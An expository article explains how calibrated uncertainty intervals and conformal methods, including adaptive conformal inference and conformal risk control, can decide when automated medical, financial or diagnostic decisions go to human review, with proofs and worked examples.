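# Using calibrated uncertainty intervals to decide when automated decisions need human review

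## How an uncertainty interval decides whether a machine acts

Automated systems often make the same kind of decision repeatedly. A hospital program may score every patient on a ward each hour, and a bank's risk model may set a new loss limit each trading day. Each decision depends on a forecast, and some forecasts are wrong. A prediction interval is a range, reported with the forecast, that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. When the outcome is a category ("will survive", "will die"), the counterpart is a prediction set, which lists the plausible categories.

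An uncertainty interval can determine who handles a case, as well as inform a reader. Systems that use intervals this way have a gate, which is a rule that uses the interval at each step to either let the machine act or send the case elsewhere. Sending a case elsewhere is called deferral, and the share of cases deferred is the deferral rate. The idea that a classifier should decline some cases is older than the current methods. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces it back to Chow's optimal rejection rule for uncertain cases. The paper's own rule accounts for the cost of human review and the rate of human error.

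### The loop

The system forecasts the outcome from the latest data and puts an interval around the forecast. If the interval passes a decision rule, called the gate, the machine acts. Otherwise a person decides, or the system orders a further test or falls back on a safe default. Once the outcome is known, anyone can check whether the interval contained it. An outcome outside its interval is a miss, and coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The system adds the result to the record of past errors and moves on to the next patient, hour or trading day.

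A deferred case can go to another model before it goes to a person. *COINS* (2026) describes cascades in which a lightweight model handles routine cases, a more capable model handles uncertain ones, and a person handles only those that are still difficult. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, fits this into ordinary decision theory by treating abstention as another available action. An analyst can give abstention a fixed penalty or the value of the final decision after review. The choice matters because a fixed penalty is the same whether the reviewer is usually right or usually wrong.

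### Four rules for the gate

Four rules recur, and a system can combine them.

1. Defer when the interval is wide. A program that suggests drug doses makes no suggestion when the plausible doses range too broadly to pick one.
2. Defer when the interval straddles a decision threshold. A glucose monitor calls a nurse when part of the forecast range lies below the danger line and part above it.
3. Act only if the worst value in the interval is tolerable. A trading system takes a position only if the bank could bear the largest loss in the range.
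4. Defer when the input is unlike past data. A model built on adult patients sends every child to a doctor.

A wide interval can still support a decision, and a narrow one can fail to, depending on where it lies relative to the decision threshold. If the only worry is glucose falling below 70, a forecast of 190 to 310 is wide but harmless, while a forecast of 66 to 74 is narrow but leaves open whether glucose will fall too low. When an interval is too wide to act on, the designer can accept lower coverage instead of deferring to a human. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), on adjusting medication for Parkinson's disease, found that intervals with a 95% target were too wide to guide precise dosing and settled on an 80% target. The intervals were then a third as long on average, and one outcome in five fell outside them.

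The worst-value rule finds the worst result that any value in the interval could produce for each available action, then chooses the action whose worst result is best. Simeone proves that if the interval contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen action does at least as well as its worst case with that same probability. This is a value-at-risk guarantee, the kind of bound that banks put on losses. If the available actions include a safe default, the rule also acts as a gate, because the machine departs from the default only when another action has a better worst case. The rule suits decision-makers who want protection against bad outcomes, but those who care about average results need to know how likely each value is, which an interval doesn't show.

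An interval computed from a model's errors on adults is unreliable for a child, so it helps to check whether each input resembles the data used to compute the interval. COMPOSER, a hospital system that predicts sepsis, includes such a check.

When the output is a category, uncertainty is measured by the number of labels in the prediction set rather than the width of an interval. The machine acts when the set holds exactly one label and otherwise defers to a person. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* tested this approach on 789 lymphoma samples from an outside data set. The underlying classifier got 129 of them wrong, and the conformal version flagged 112 of those as uncertain, for expert review. That is a good detection rate, but it doesn't show how many correct classifications were also sent to experts. That number matters because flagging all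 789 samples would have caught every error.

### Building an interval from past errors

All of this assumes that an interval contains the true value about as often as its stated confidence implies, and many do not. *Degrees of uncertainty* compared two methods for calculating intervals around estimates of core body temperature. At a stated confidence of 90%, the intervals from ECTemp, an existing method, contained the true value 14.78% of the time, while those from a conformal model contained it 94.75% of the time.

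Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set the width of an interval from a model's past errors. The simplest member is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, lay out in four steps:

1. Divide the past cases into two parts and fit the forecasting model on the first part only.
2. Run the fitted model on the second part, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
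3. Sort these n errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new case, issue the forecast plus or minus q.

Keeping some cases out of training matters because a model's errors on its training cases are usually smaller than its errors on new ones. The model's errors on those held-out cases are a representative sample of the errors to expect in use.

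Suppose a hospital ward uses a system that forecasts each patient's blood glucose an hour ahead and can keep an insulin drip running without human approval. The hospital considers glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) dangerous. The developers have 99 past forecasts, with outcomes, that they did not use to fit the model. For a 90% target, they sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position k = 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose that error is 18 mg/dL. A forecast of 95 then gives a range of 77 to 113, which is entirely above 70, so the system keeps the drip running. A forecast of 82 gives a range of 64 to 100, which includes values below 70, so the system calls a nurse.

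Every interval in the example has the same width, so the gate amounts to a fixed cutoff that keeps the drip running when the forecast is above 88. Without an interval, the cutoff would have been 70. The difference of 18 is a safety margin derived from evidence through calibration.

The danger line is set separately from the interval, and hospitals disagree about it. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* found 73 hospitals that listed a low-glucose limit for adults at which staff must urgently notify a physician. Of these, 51 set the limit below 54 mg/dL, 15 set it at 54, and only one set it at 70. If the line in the example moved to 54, the same forecast of 82, with the same interval, would no longer need a nurse's review.

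If every interval is 36 mg/dL wide, the first gate rule, which defers when the interval is wide, will defer either every case or none. The usual remedy is to scale the errors. The model also estimates how noisy each case is, and the developers divide each past error by that estimate and take the 90th smallest ratio. Suppose that ratio is 1.5, another invented figure. A steady patient with an estimated noise of 6 gets an interval of plus or minus 9 (1.5 × 6), and an erratic one with an estimate of 20 gets plus or minus 30. If both have a forecast of 82, their intervals are 73 to 91 and 52 to 112, so the machine acts for the steady patient and calls a nurse for the erratic one.

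*Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* estimates glucose from real optical and skin-conductance sensor data. The method runs a neural network 200 times on the same input, switching off random parts of the network each time, and uses the spread of the 200 answers as the noise estimate. It then scales that spread into an interval using a calibration set, a tenth of the training data held back before fitting.

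### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes that the new patient's error, which is still unknown, and the 99 old errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks from smallest to largest. In the lowest 90 ranks, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, so the interval contains the outcome. The probability that the interval contains the outcome is therefore exactly 90% if no two errors tie, and at least 90% if some do.

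The guarantee holds even when the model is bad, because large errors make q large and the intervals wide enough to reach the 90% target. It also holds for small samples, but the intervals can become too wide to be useful. With fewer than nine past errors, the formula for a 90% target calls for a rank higher than the number of errors in the list, and only an infinite interval keeps the guarantee.

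### An average over cases

A coverage of 90% is weaker than it sounds, because it is an average, in two respects.

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets. The ward in the example collected one set of 99 errors, and a different set might have put q at 16 or 21. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when cases are independent draws from one population, a system's coverage over all its future cases follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 1 − α and a variance of α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 99 errors and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. A hospital that followed the method correctly could therefore, by chance, have only 85% coverage for as long as it kept the same q. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point.

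The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 80% of a ward's patients are stable and the intervals cover 95% of their outcomes, while the other 20% are unstable and the intervals cover only 70% of theirs. Average coverage is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though the patients who most need a warning get the least reliable intervals. A nurse therefore cannot read 90% as the chance that a particular patient's interval is right.

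Real data show the same unevenness. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* calibrated day and night measurements separately and generally needed wider intervals at night, possibly because blood pressure varies more then. A single width would probably have been too narrow at night and too wide by day. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care and split patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement. With a single threshold, coverage in the worse of the two groups was off target by an average of 2.9 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the data set and model. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced this to between 1.7 and 5.2 points.

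Grouping helps up to a point. When You and colleagues evaluated hospitals one at a time in the larger of their two data sets, the gain shrank for all three models and became a loss for one. Too little coverage at one hospital had offset too much at another when the hospitals were evaluated together. Ever finer groups do not solve this problem either, because some kinds of case-by-case coverage are impossible to guarantee without further assumptions about the data, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show.

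### When new cases stop resembling old ones

Distribution shift is a change in the cases or outcomes that makes past errors a poor guide to new ones. It breaks the first step of the counting argument, because a new error from a different population is no longer equally likely to take each rank. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the resulting loss of coverage by a weighted sum of distances between the distribution of each old data point and that of the new one. Coverage falls only slightly under a small drift but can fall almost to zero under a large one.

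*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) measured the effect of a moderate shift, using a data set on airfoils. The test changed the mix of inputs but not the relation between inputs and outcomes. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it.

A model calibrated at some hospitals can miss its coverage target at another. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) predicted sepsis deaths from gene activity, holding out each of four patient cohorts in turn. One type of model kept its average coverage at 91%, but others fell substantially short of the 90% target even though they ranked patients by risk about as well. Calibrating on outcomes from the held-out cohort brought coverage close to the target for every type, which indicates that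 differences between hospitals caused the shortfall, not the conformal step. However, a hospital that has just installed the system has no outcomes of its own to calibrate on.

The designer of a gate should worry most about a population shift that leaves the intervals looking confident. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers for chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in India, where 62.5% of the patients had the disease, and then applied them to 97 patients in Boston, of whom 23.7% had it. Against a 90% target, coverage fell from between 80% and 98% on the Indian data to between 21% and 25% in Boston. The logistic regression model still gave all 97 patients a single-label set, so a gate that acts on single labels would have deferred nobody and been wrong about 74 people. This was a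 deliberately harsh test on a small sample, with seven of the 24 inputs missing in Boston and filled in from the Indian data, so the size of the drop doesn't predict what would happen in an ordinary deployment. The same kind of failure can still occur there, because the gate's threshold for uncertainty was set on the old population.

A shift in the data can also send more cases to human review. In *The dashboard says "perfect"*, a study of systems that detect network intrusions, a standard model's coverage fell from 90% to between 14.5% and 38% on traffic from another year. The share of cases without a single-label set rose to between 42% and 85%. That many cases would have overwhelmed reviewers, which would at least have made the problem noticeable.

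Some methods extend the coverage guarantee to shifts that the designer can describe beforehand. If the change in the mix of inputs is known, weighting past errors to match the new mix can restore coverage. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the guarantee to every change in a class that the designer specifies in advance. Adaptive conformal inference needs no such description. It widens the next interval when an outcome falls outside the current one and narrows it otherwise.

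### Twenty-four decisions a day

Misses add up when a system makes frequent decisions, even if a 10% chance of a miss seems acceptable for any one of them. A system that decides every hour at 90% coverage would average 2.4 misses per patient over the day's 24 decisions. If misses were independent, a day without one would come about once in twelve or thirteen days. The glucose monitors in *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) take a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, so a gate that ran at each reading with the same coverage would average nearly 29 misses a day.

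Even well-calibrated intervals miss some outcomes. *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* forecast hourly arrivals and calibrated its intervals on errors from the last 14 days of training data. Its 90% intervals had an average width of 15.5 patients and covered 91.4% of outcomes, so the number of arrivals fell outside the range for about two hours a day.

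Not every miss does harm. In the glucose example, a range of 77 to 113 misses if the patient turns out to be at 120 or 74, but neither value is below the danger line of 70. A miss is harmful when the machine acted and the patient's glucose turned out to be below 70. The coverage figure doesn't show how many of the 2.4 misses are harmful.

The timing of misses also matters. An average of 2.4 a day could mean two or three every day, or nine days with none followed by one on which all 24 intervals miss. The second pattern is a realistic possibility because hourly readings from one patient are not exchangeable, meaning that their order carries information. A patient who is deteriorating at three o'clock is probably still deteriorating at four, and if the model's interval misses at three, the next one is likely to miss too.

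Views differ on whether the designer of such a system should calibrate the interval, the loss from a decision, or the probability behind the decision. These views can be tested by checking whether misses cluster at particular steps, whether coverage holds among the cases on which the machine acts, and whether the intervals are narrow enough to use. It also matters whether the people who receive the deferred cases decide them well, and how soon anyone notices when the intervals begin to fail.

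## The case for intervals with guaranteed coverage

Some people argue that the designer should calibrate the interval and let the decision follow from it, because whoever runs a gate often can't inspect the model behind it. A hospital may buy its glucose forecaster from a company that keeps the workings secret, and the company itself may not know when its neural network will go wrong. Conformal methods need only the forecasts and the outcomes, so the hospital can put intervals around a forecaster it has no reason to trust. Because a poor forecaster gets wide intervals, a gate that defers on wide intervals would send most of its cases to nurses, which is expensive but safer than letting a poor model act.

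The guarantee is also easy to audit by counting. If a system issues 1,000 intervals with a 90% target, about 100 outcomes should fall outside their intervals. An auditor can check this from a log of intervals and outcomes, without access to the model.

These coverage guarantees depend on new cases resembling old ones, which they did not in Eniolade's kidney-disease study. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed adaptive conformal inference (ACI) for data that change in unknown ways. ACI adjusts its intervals based on whether earlier ones missed the true outcome, and its long-run coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data are generated.

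### How the interval responds to misses

ACI keeps the forecaster and the record of past errors and adds one number, α(t), the miss rate that the system uses to set the interval at step t. It normally starts at the real target, α. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Find the error size that a share 1 − α(t) of past errors stay within, and issue the forecast plus or minus that size.
2. When the outcome arrives, set err(t) to 1 if it fell outside the interval and to 0 if it fell inside.
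3. Compute α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)), where the step size γ is a small positive constant.

Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With these values, a hit raises α(t) by 0.0005, which tends to narrow the next interval slightly, and a miss lowers it by 0.0045, which tends to widen it. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α(t) stays level only while one step in ten is a miss. On the glucose ward, the system would start with the 90th smallest of its 99 past errors. After ten misses in a row, α(t) would be 0.055 and the system would use the 95th smallest.

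### Why long-run coverage reaches the target

The first step of the proof is to show that α(t) stays bounded. If α(t) falls below zero, the interval has to be wide enough to cover more than 100% of past errors. No finite width can do that, so the interval becomes unbounded and can't miss. The next update then raises α(t). If α(t) rises above 1, the interval is empty, every outcome counts as a miss, and the next update lowers α(t). Each update moves α(t) by less than γ, so α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

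Now add up the updates. If M is the number of misses in the first T steps, then

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − M),

which rearranges to

M/T − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The left side is the gap between the actual miss rate and the target. On the right, the numerator is bounded and the denominator keeps growing, so the gap shrinks to zero. Putting in the limits on α(T+1) gives the bound that Gibbs and Candès state:

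|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

This argument does not use probability, so it holds for a deteriorating patient or a crashing market. It would hold even if an adversary who knew the algorithm chose every outcome.

The bound becomes tighter the longer the system runs. With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it is 181/T after T steps. After 250 steps that is about 0.72, so the miss rate could be anything from zero to 82%, too wide a range to be useful. After 10,000 steps it is 0.018, and the miss rate must lie between about 8% and 12%. A ward that makes a decision every hour reaches 10,000 steps in about 14 months, while a bank that sets one limit each trading day needs about 40 years.

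The proof gives a tighter limit than the bound when there are too many misses. The bound's large term, 1 − α(1) = 0.9, covers the case of too few misses. For too many, the same equation gives an excess of at most (α(1) + γ)/γ, which is 0.105/0.005 = 21. At any step, then, the system has had at most 21 more misses than a tenth of its steps so far. After 250 steps the miss rate can be no higher than 18.4%, though all 21 excess misses could fall on the same day. An auditor who counted 22 excess misses would know that the software wasn't following the rule, whatever had happened to the patients.

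### Unbounded intervals and the step size

ACI can produce unbounded intervals, which are a defect for someone who wants a forecast but useful for a gate. An unbounded interval contains values on both sides of every decision threshold, so the machine can't act and the case automatically goes to a person.

The designer's choice of step size, γ, determines how many consecutive misses it takes for this to happen. In a ward with a long record of past errors and α(t) at 0.1, it takes 23 misses in a row to push α(t) below zero when γ = 0.005, which is nearly a full day of hourly decisions. It takes only three when γ = 0.05. In both cases α(t) falls far enough below zero that the next seven decisions go to the nurse before the intervals become finite again.

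A larger step also tightens the long-run bound, but Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, warn that large steps generate frequent infinite intervals. Those intervals count as hits, so a system can keep its coverage on target partly by giving no usable forecast. They also show that ACI lengthens intervals when the data are exchangeable and no adaptation is needed. For normally distributed errors, a 99% target and a step size of 0.05, the intervals are 3.38% longer on average than a fixed method's, which seems a small increase in return for protection against shifts.

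Gibbs and Candès found that the best step size depends on how fast the environment is changing, which nobody knows in advance. Their 2023 paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, removes the need to choose one by running several copies of ACI at once and giving more weight to those that have done well recently. The experiments used eight copies, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. This method improves coverage over short stretches, but with constant settings the long-run miss rate no longer has to converge exactly to the target. Gibbs and Candès found the resulting bias too small to matter in practice. Alternatively, the steps can shrink over time so that the interval can settle when the data are stable. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) extends the long-run bound to that case.

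### Tests on shifting data

Gibbs and Candès first tried ACI on stock volatility. They forecast each day's squared return with a standard financial model, refitted on the last 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. ACI's coverage stayed near 90%, varying about as much as it would if misses were random and independent. A fixed conformal method's coverage strayed far from the target, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae the method failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The main comparison shows four of the 12 stocks tested, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the contrast is larger than it would be for stocks chosen at random. ACI did well on all 12.

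Their other test used county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results come in. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed near 90% throughout.

Zaffran and colleagues ran a simpler simulation that is closer to the hourly ward, because each forecast error was almost the same as the one before it. Over 500 steps, intervals with a fixed miss rate covered 72.6% of outcomes even though the calibration set kept updating, and the misses came in unbroken runs. ACI covered 90% with a step size of 0.01 and 92% with 0.05.

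ACI can't make up for a badly chosen measure of error. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each stock's forecast error by its predicted volatility, ACI's coverage varied much more widely around the target. The method also requires the outcome at every step, and they left delayed outcomes as an open problem. This restriction is minor for a glucose monitor but serious for a lender, who never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

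### From coverage to decisions

The argument so far shows that a system can achieve its target coverage, but not that a decision-maker should want coverage. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) argues that decision-makers should want it if they want their results to stay above some minimum with high probability.

In their setting, a decision-maker sees a case x and picks an action a(x), and the result has a utility u(a, y) that depends on an unknown outcome y. The decision-maker also states a floor ν(x) for each case. The floors must hold with probability at least 1 − α over all cases:

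Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to maximize the average floor. A decision-maker who knew the full probability distribution could search over every possible policy.

Suppose the decision-maker sees only a prediction set C(x) with coverage of at least 1 − α, and applies the worst-value rule, also called max-min, to it. By the theorem, the highest average floor is the same in both problems, and any best solution to one converts into a best solution to the other. The max-min rule therefore achieves this highest average floor when the prediction set is suitably built.

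The proof works by converting in each direction.

- Start with any policy and its floors. Let C(x) contain every outcome for which the chosen action reaches its floor. The true outcome is in C(x) exactly when the floor holds, so coverage is at least 1 − α. The original action does no worse than ν(x) anywhere in the set, and the max-min action has a worst case at least as good. (If a set is empty, add the outcome that allows the highest possible utility. Coverage can't fall as a result.)
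- Start with any prediction set that has the required coverage. Take the max-min action and use its worst result over the set as the floor. The floor holds whenever the set contains the outcome, which happens with probability at least 1 − α.

Simeone gives the clearest current statement of the case. For a single observation and a known distribution, the best action for a risk-averse agent is the max-min action over an optimally chosen prediction set.

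The first half of the proof builds the set from an action that somebody has already chosen, so whoever builds the set still needs probabilities and utilities. The theorem shows that the person or program at the gate can work from the set alone.

### A treatment example

Suppose a system must either give a patient a drug or wait, and a doctor has scored each result from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

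| Patient's condition | Probability | Treat | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild infection that clears by itself | 84% | 7 | 10 |
| Serious infection that the drug cures | 7% | 8 | 1 |
| Other illness that the drug makes worse | 9% | 0 | 4 |

With α = 0.1, treating has a floor of 7, because it scores at least 7 with probability 91%. Waiting has a floor of 4, because it scores at least 4 with probability 93% but 10 with probability only 84%. A decision-maker who wants the highest floor should treat.

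The max-min rule gives the same answer if the prediction set contains the two infections, which together have a probability of 91%. The worst result over that set is 7 for treating and 1 for waiting, so the system treats, with a floor of 7. A common method instead adds conditions from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 90%, which gives a set containing the mild infection and the other illness. The worst result over that set is 0 for treating and 4 for waiting, so the system waits, with a floor of 4 that is valid but lower than necessary.

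A gate can also defer, and the choice of α can determine whether it does. Suppose that calling a doctor is worth 6 whatever the patient has. At 90% coverage, the system still treats, because the worst result of treating is 7. At 95%, no two conditions have a high enough combined probability, so the set must contain all three. The worst result is then 0 for treating and 1 for waiting, so the system calls the doctor.

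The example also shows a weakness in the objective. Treating is the risk-averse choice at 90%, yet 9% of treated patients score 0, while no patient who waits scores below 1. As Simeone points out, a floor of this kind limits how often results fall below it but not how far. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) instead minimises the average of the worst losses. In the example, the worst 10% of results average 0.7 for treating and 1.9 for waiting, so on that measure the system should wait. Waiting also has the better average over all patients, 8.83 against 6.44.

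### Building the sets and testing them

Because the true probabilities are unknown in practice, Kiyani and colleagues' method, Risk-Averse Calibration, uses the model's estimates to shape the sets and then tunes a single number on a calibration set until coverage reaches the target. As with other conformal methods, the coverage guarantee holds even when the estimates are bad, provided past and new cases are exchangeable, but bad estimates lower the floors.

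The method was tested on chest X-rays from healthy patients and patients with pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung opacity. The system could do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. For a COVID-19 patient, doing nothing scored 0, quarantine scored 10 and more tests scored 8. For a healthy patient, doing nothing scored 10, quarantine scored 2 and more tests scored 4. The main comparison method treated a calibrated classifier's probabilities as correct and chose the action with the highest expected score.

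The competing method had the best average score, as expected, because it was designed to maximize that score. It also selected no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced that share to below 10%, with an average score less than 5% lower. It also had higher score floors and higher average scores than three other ways of building conformal sets.

The 60% figure is probably due in part to a weak classifier. With these scores, doing nothing can beat more tests only if the classifier gives COVID-19 less than three-quarters of the probability it gives a normal scan, so it must often have failed to recognise the disease. That makes the result more relevant to a gate, because a hospital most needs protection when its classifier is weak. But the result doesn't settle which objective is right, because if missing a COVID-19 case is worse than the table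 implies, the designer could lower its score below 0 and keep maximising the average.

In the other experiment, a system decided whether to recommend films. A recommendation scored the viewer's rating minus 3, and no recommendation scored 0. With α = 0.05, the method made 75% fewer recommendations of films the viewer had rated 1 or 2, and its average score was 15% lower. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a bad film puts a viewer off the service, which the scores don't measure.

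Later papers relax the original theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes the outcome is fixed before anyone acts, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a glucose level that depends on whether the insulin drip keeps running. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min result to a separate prediction set for each action. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best decision rule for someone who has only a coverage guarantee but wants a low expected loss.

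The max-min rule can also use ACI's intervals. A result can fall below its floor only when the interval misses the true value. With the step size of 0.005, this happens on at most a tenth of the steps plus 21 more, for any sequence of data. The claim that the rule loses nothing doesn't carry over, because it holds only for a fixed distribution and sets built around the utilities.

### An average guarantee

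Proponents concede that coverage is guaranteed only on average. For ACI the average is over time, so coverage can be right in the long run but wrong at the steps that matter. A system that issued an unbounded interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage and be useless. Coverage alone can't rule this out, so *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) adds small average width as a secondary objective.

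Risk-Averse Calibration guarantees coverage only on average over patients. The optimal solution gives each patient a separate level of coverage, and only the average has to reach 1 − α. Patients get less coverage when more would lower the floor a lot. The optimisation can therefore leave the hardest patients with almost no coverage, even though a hospital would most want to protect them. Simeone's version avoids this by requiring coverage for each observation separately, but it assumes a known distribution, and conformal methods can't guarantee coverage for each observation from data alone.

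Kiyani and colleagues accept that an average guarantee may not be enough in many practical settings. They note that their results extend to patient groups the designer specifies, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires coverage for each action separately. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), Hullman, Wu and colleagues question more broadly whether coverage guarantees match human decision-makers' goals.

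*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for data that arrive in sequence. The method guarantees coverage within any groups the designer chooses, including overlapping ones, even if an adversary picks the data. In simulations by Gibbs and Candès, however, it adjusted slowly when conditions changed. The designer also has to define the groups from the model's inputs, which may not distinguish the hours in which a forecaster is about to fail.

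## The case for controlling the cost of decisions instead

Kiyani and colleagues' best prediction sets depend on the cost of each outcome. Some researchers conclude that the sets are an unnecessary step, because a designer who has to state the costs anyway can calibrate the decision rule against them directly. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for decisions made in sequence.

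The main argument for tracking harm instead of misses is that much forecast uncertainty never affects a decision. Adaptive conformal inference widens its next interval even after a harmless miss, such as a glucose reading above the forecast range, and the wider interval may then trigger a nurse visit that the patient doesn't need. A system that tracked only harm would ignore that miss. It would also respond differently to a patient whose glucose fell to 69 mg/dL and one whose glucose fell to 40, while a system that counts misses would treat them the same.

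### Choosing a setting from past losses

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction from misses to other losses. The designer needs a dial that makes the system bolder and a loss that never falls as the dial goes up. The method picks the boldest setting at which

(sum of past losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of past cases, B is the largest possible loss on one case, and ε is the limit on the average loss.

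In an invented example, a lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of default. The lender automatically approves applicants whose estimate is below a cutoff and sends the rest to a loan officer. The loss is the amount the lender loses on an automatically approved loan, up to $10,000, and zero if the applicant goes to the officer. The lender wants to lose at most $100 per applicant on average. It has records of 999 past applicants, all of whom received loans, so it can calculate the average loss each cutoff would have produced.

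| Cutoff | Machine approvals | Total loss | (Total loss + $10,000) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 450 | $39,000 | $49 |
| 4% | 560 | $62,000 | $72 |
| 5% | 640 | $84,000 | $94 |
| 6% | 690 | $95,000 | $105 |

The lender chooses 5%. A cutoff of 6% would have cost only $95 per past applicant, but the correction takes it over the limit.

The extra $10,000 stands in for the next applicant's unknown loss. If the lender knew that loss, it could choose the least strict cutoff at which all 1,000 losses averaged at most $100. When the cases are exchangeable, the new applicant is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the expected loss at that cutoff is at most $100. Assuming the new applicant loses the full $10,000 gives a cutoff at least as strict, and a stricter cutoff can't raise the loss. With only 99 past loans, the extra $10,000 alone would bring the average to $100, so the lender could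 choose only a cutoff at which no past loan had lost anything.

If the method adjusts the width of an interval, and the loss is 1 when the interval misses the true value and 0 when it contains it, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also tested it on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels the model left out. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

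The lender's limit applies to all applicants, including those who go to the officer. The loss per loan that the machine approves is $131 at the 5% cutoff. The proof would no longer work if the lender limited that figure instead, because the loss per approved loan can fall as the cutoff rises if the newly approved borrowers repay. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the worst possible one.

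*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) recovers a guarantee when the chosen setting is stable, meaning it barely changes if one case is removed from the data. For a classifier that abstains on hard cases, accuracy on the cases it does classify falls short of its target by at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1). Here α is the permitted error rate, and K is the largest number of places the cutoff moves in the ranking of cases when one is removed. With α = 0.1, n = 999 cases and an average K of 5, the shortfall is at most 0.9 percentage points.

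### Adjusting the dial as losses arrive

Conformal risk control on a fixed data set still assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Lekeufack and colleagues remove that assumption by adjusting the dial after every decision:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t)).

Here λ is the dial, and larger values make decisions bolder. η is the step size, and each loss lies between 0 and 1. They call a system that follows such a rule a conformal controller.

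Suppose the machine on the glucose ward keeps the insulin drip running when the forecast is above 138 − λ. If λ starts at 50, the cutoff is 88, as in the earlier example. When the machine acts, the loss is how far glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, divided by 30 and capped at 1. When a nurse decides, the loss is zero. With ε = 0.01 and η = 10, each hour with zero loss lowers the cutoff by 0.1. If the machine acts and glucose falls to 55, the loss is 0.5 and the cutoff rises by 4.9.

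The guarantee requires a safe setting of the dial, λ(safe). Whenever the dial stays at or below λ(safe) for some fixed number of steps, K, the average loss over those steps must be at most ε, whatever the data. Allowing K steps makes room for systems that can't stop at once, such as a robot that needs several steps to change course. If no glucose forecast is ever off by more than 68 mg/dL, λ = 0 is safe immediately and K is 1, because the machine then acts only on forecasts above 138. K can be much longer than the time a system takes to stop causing losses. If the worst case after a handover is two hours of maximum loss and none afterwards, the average takes 200 hours to fall to 1% of the maximum.

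Given such a setting, and a starting value no more than η below it, the average loss over the first T steps (for T of at least K) satisfies

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ(safe))/η + K) / T.

The proof resembles the one for ACI. Adding up the updates gives

average loss = ε + (λ(1) − λ(T+1)) / (ηT),

so the average can exceed ε by much only if the dial falls a long way. Each step moves the dial by at most η. To fall more than Kη below λ(safe), it would first have to spend K steps in a row below λ(safe). But the average loss over those steps is at most ε, so the dial ends them no lower than it began. It therefore never falls below λ(safe) − Kη, and substituting that value for λ(T+1) gives the bound.

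On the ward, the total loss can be at most 6 more than 1% of the hours so far. After 10,000 hours, the average loss is therefore at most 1.06%.

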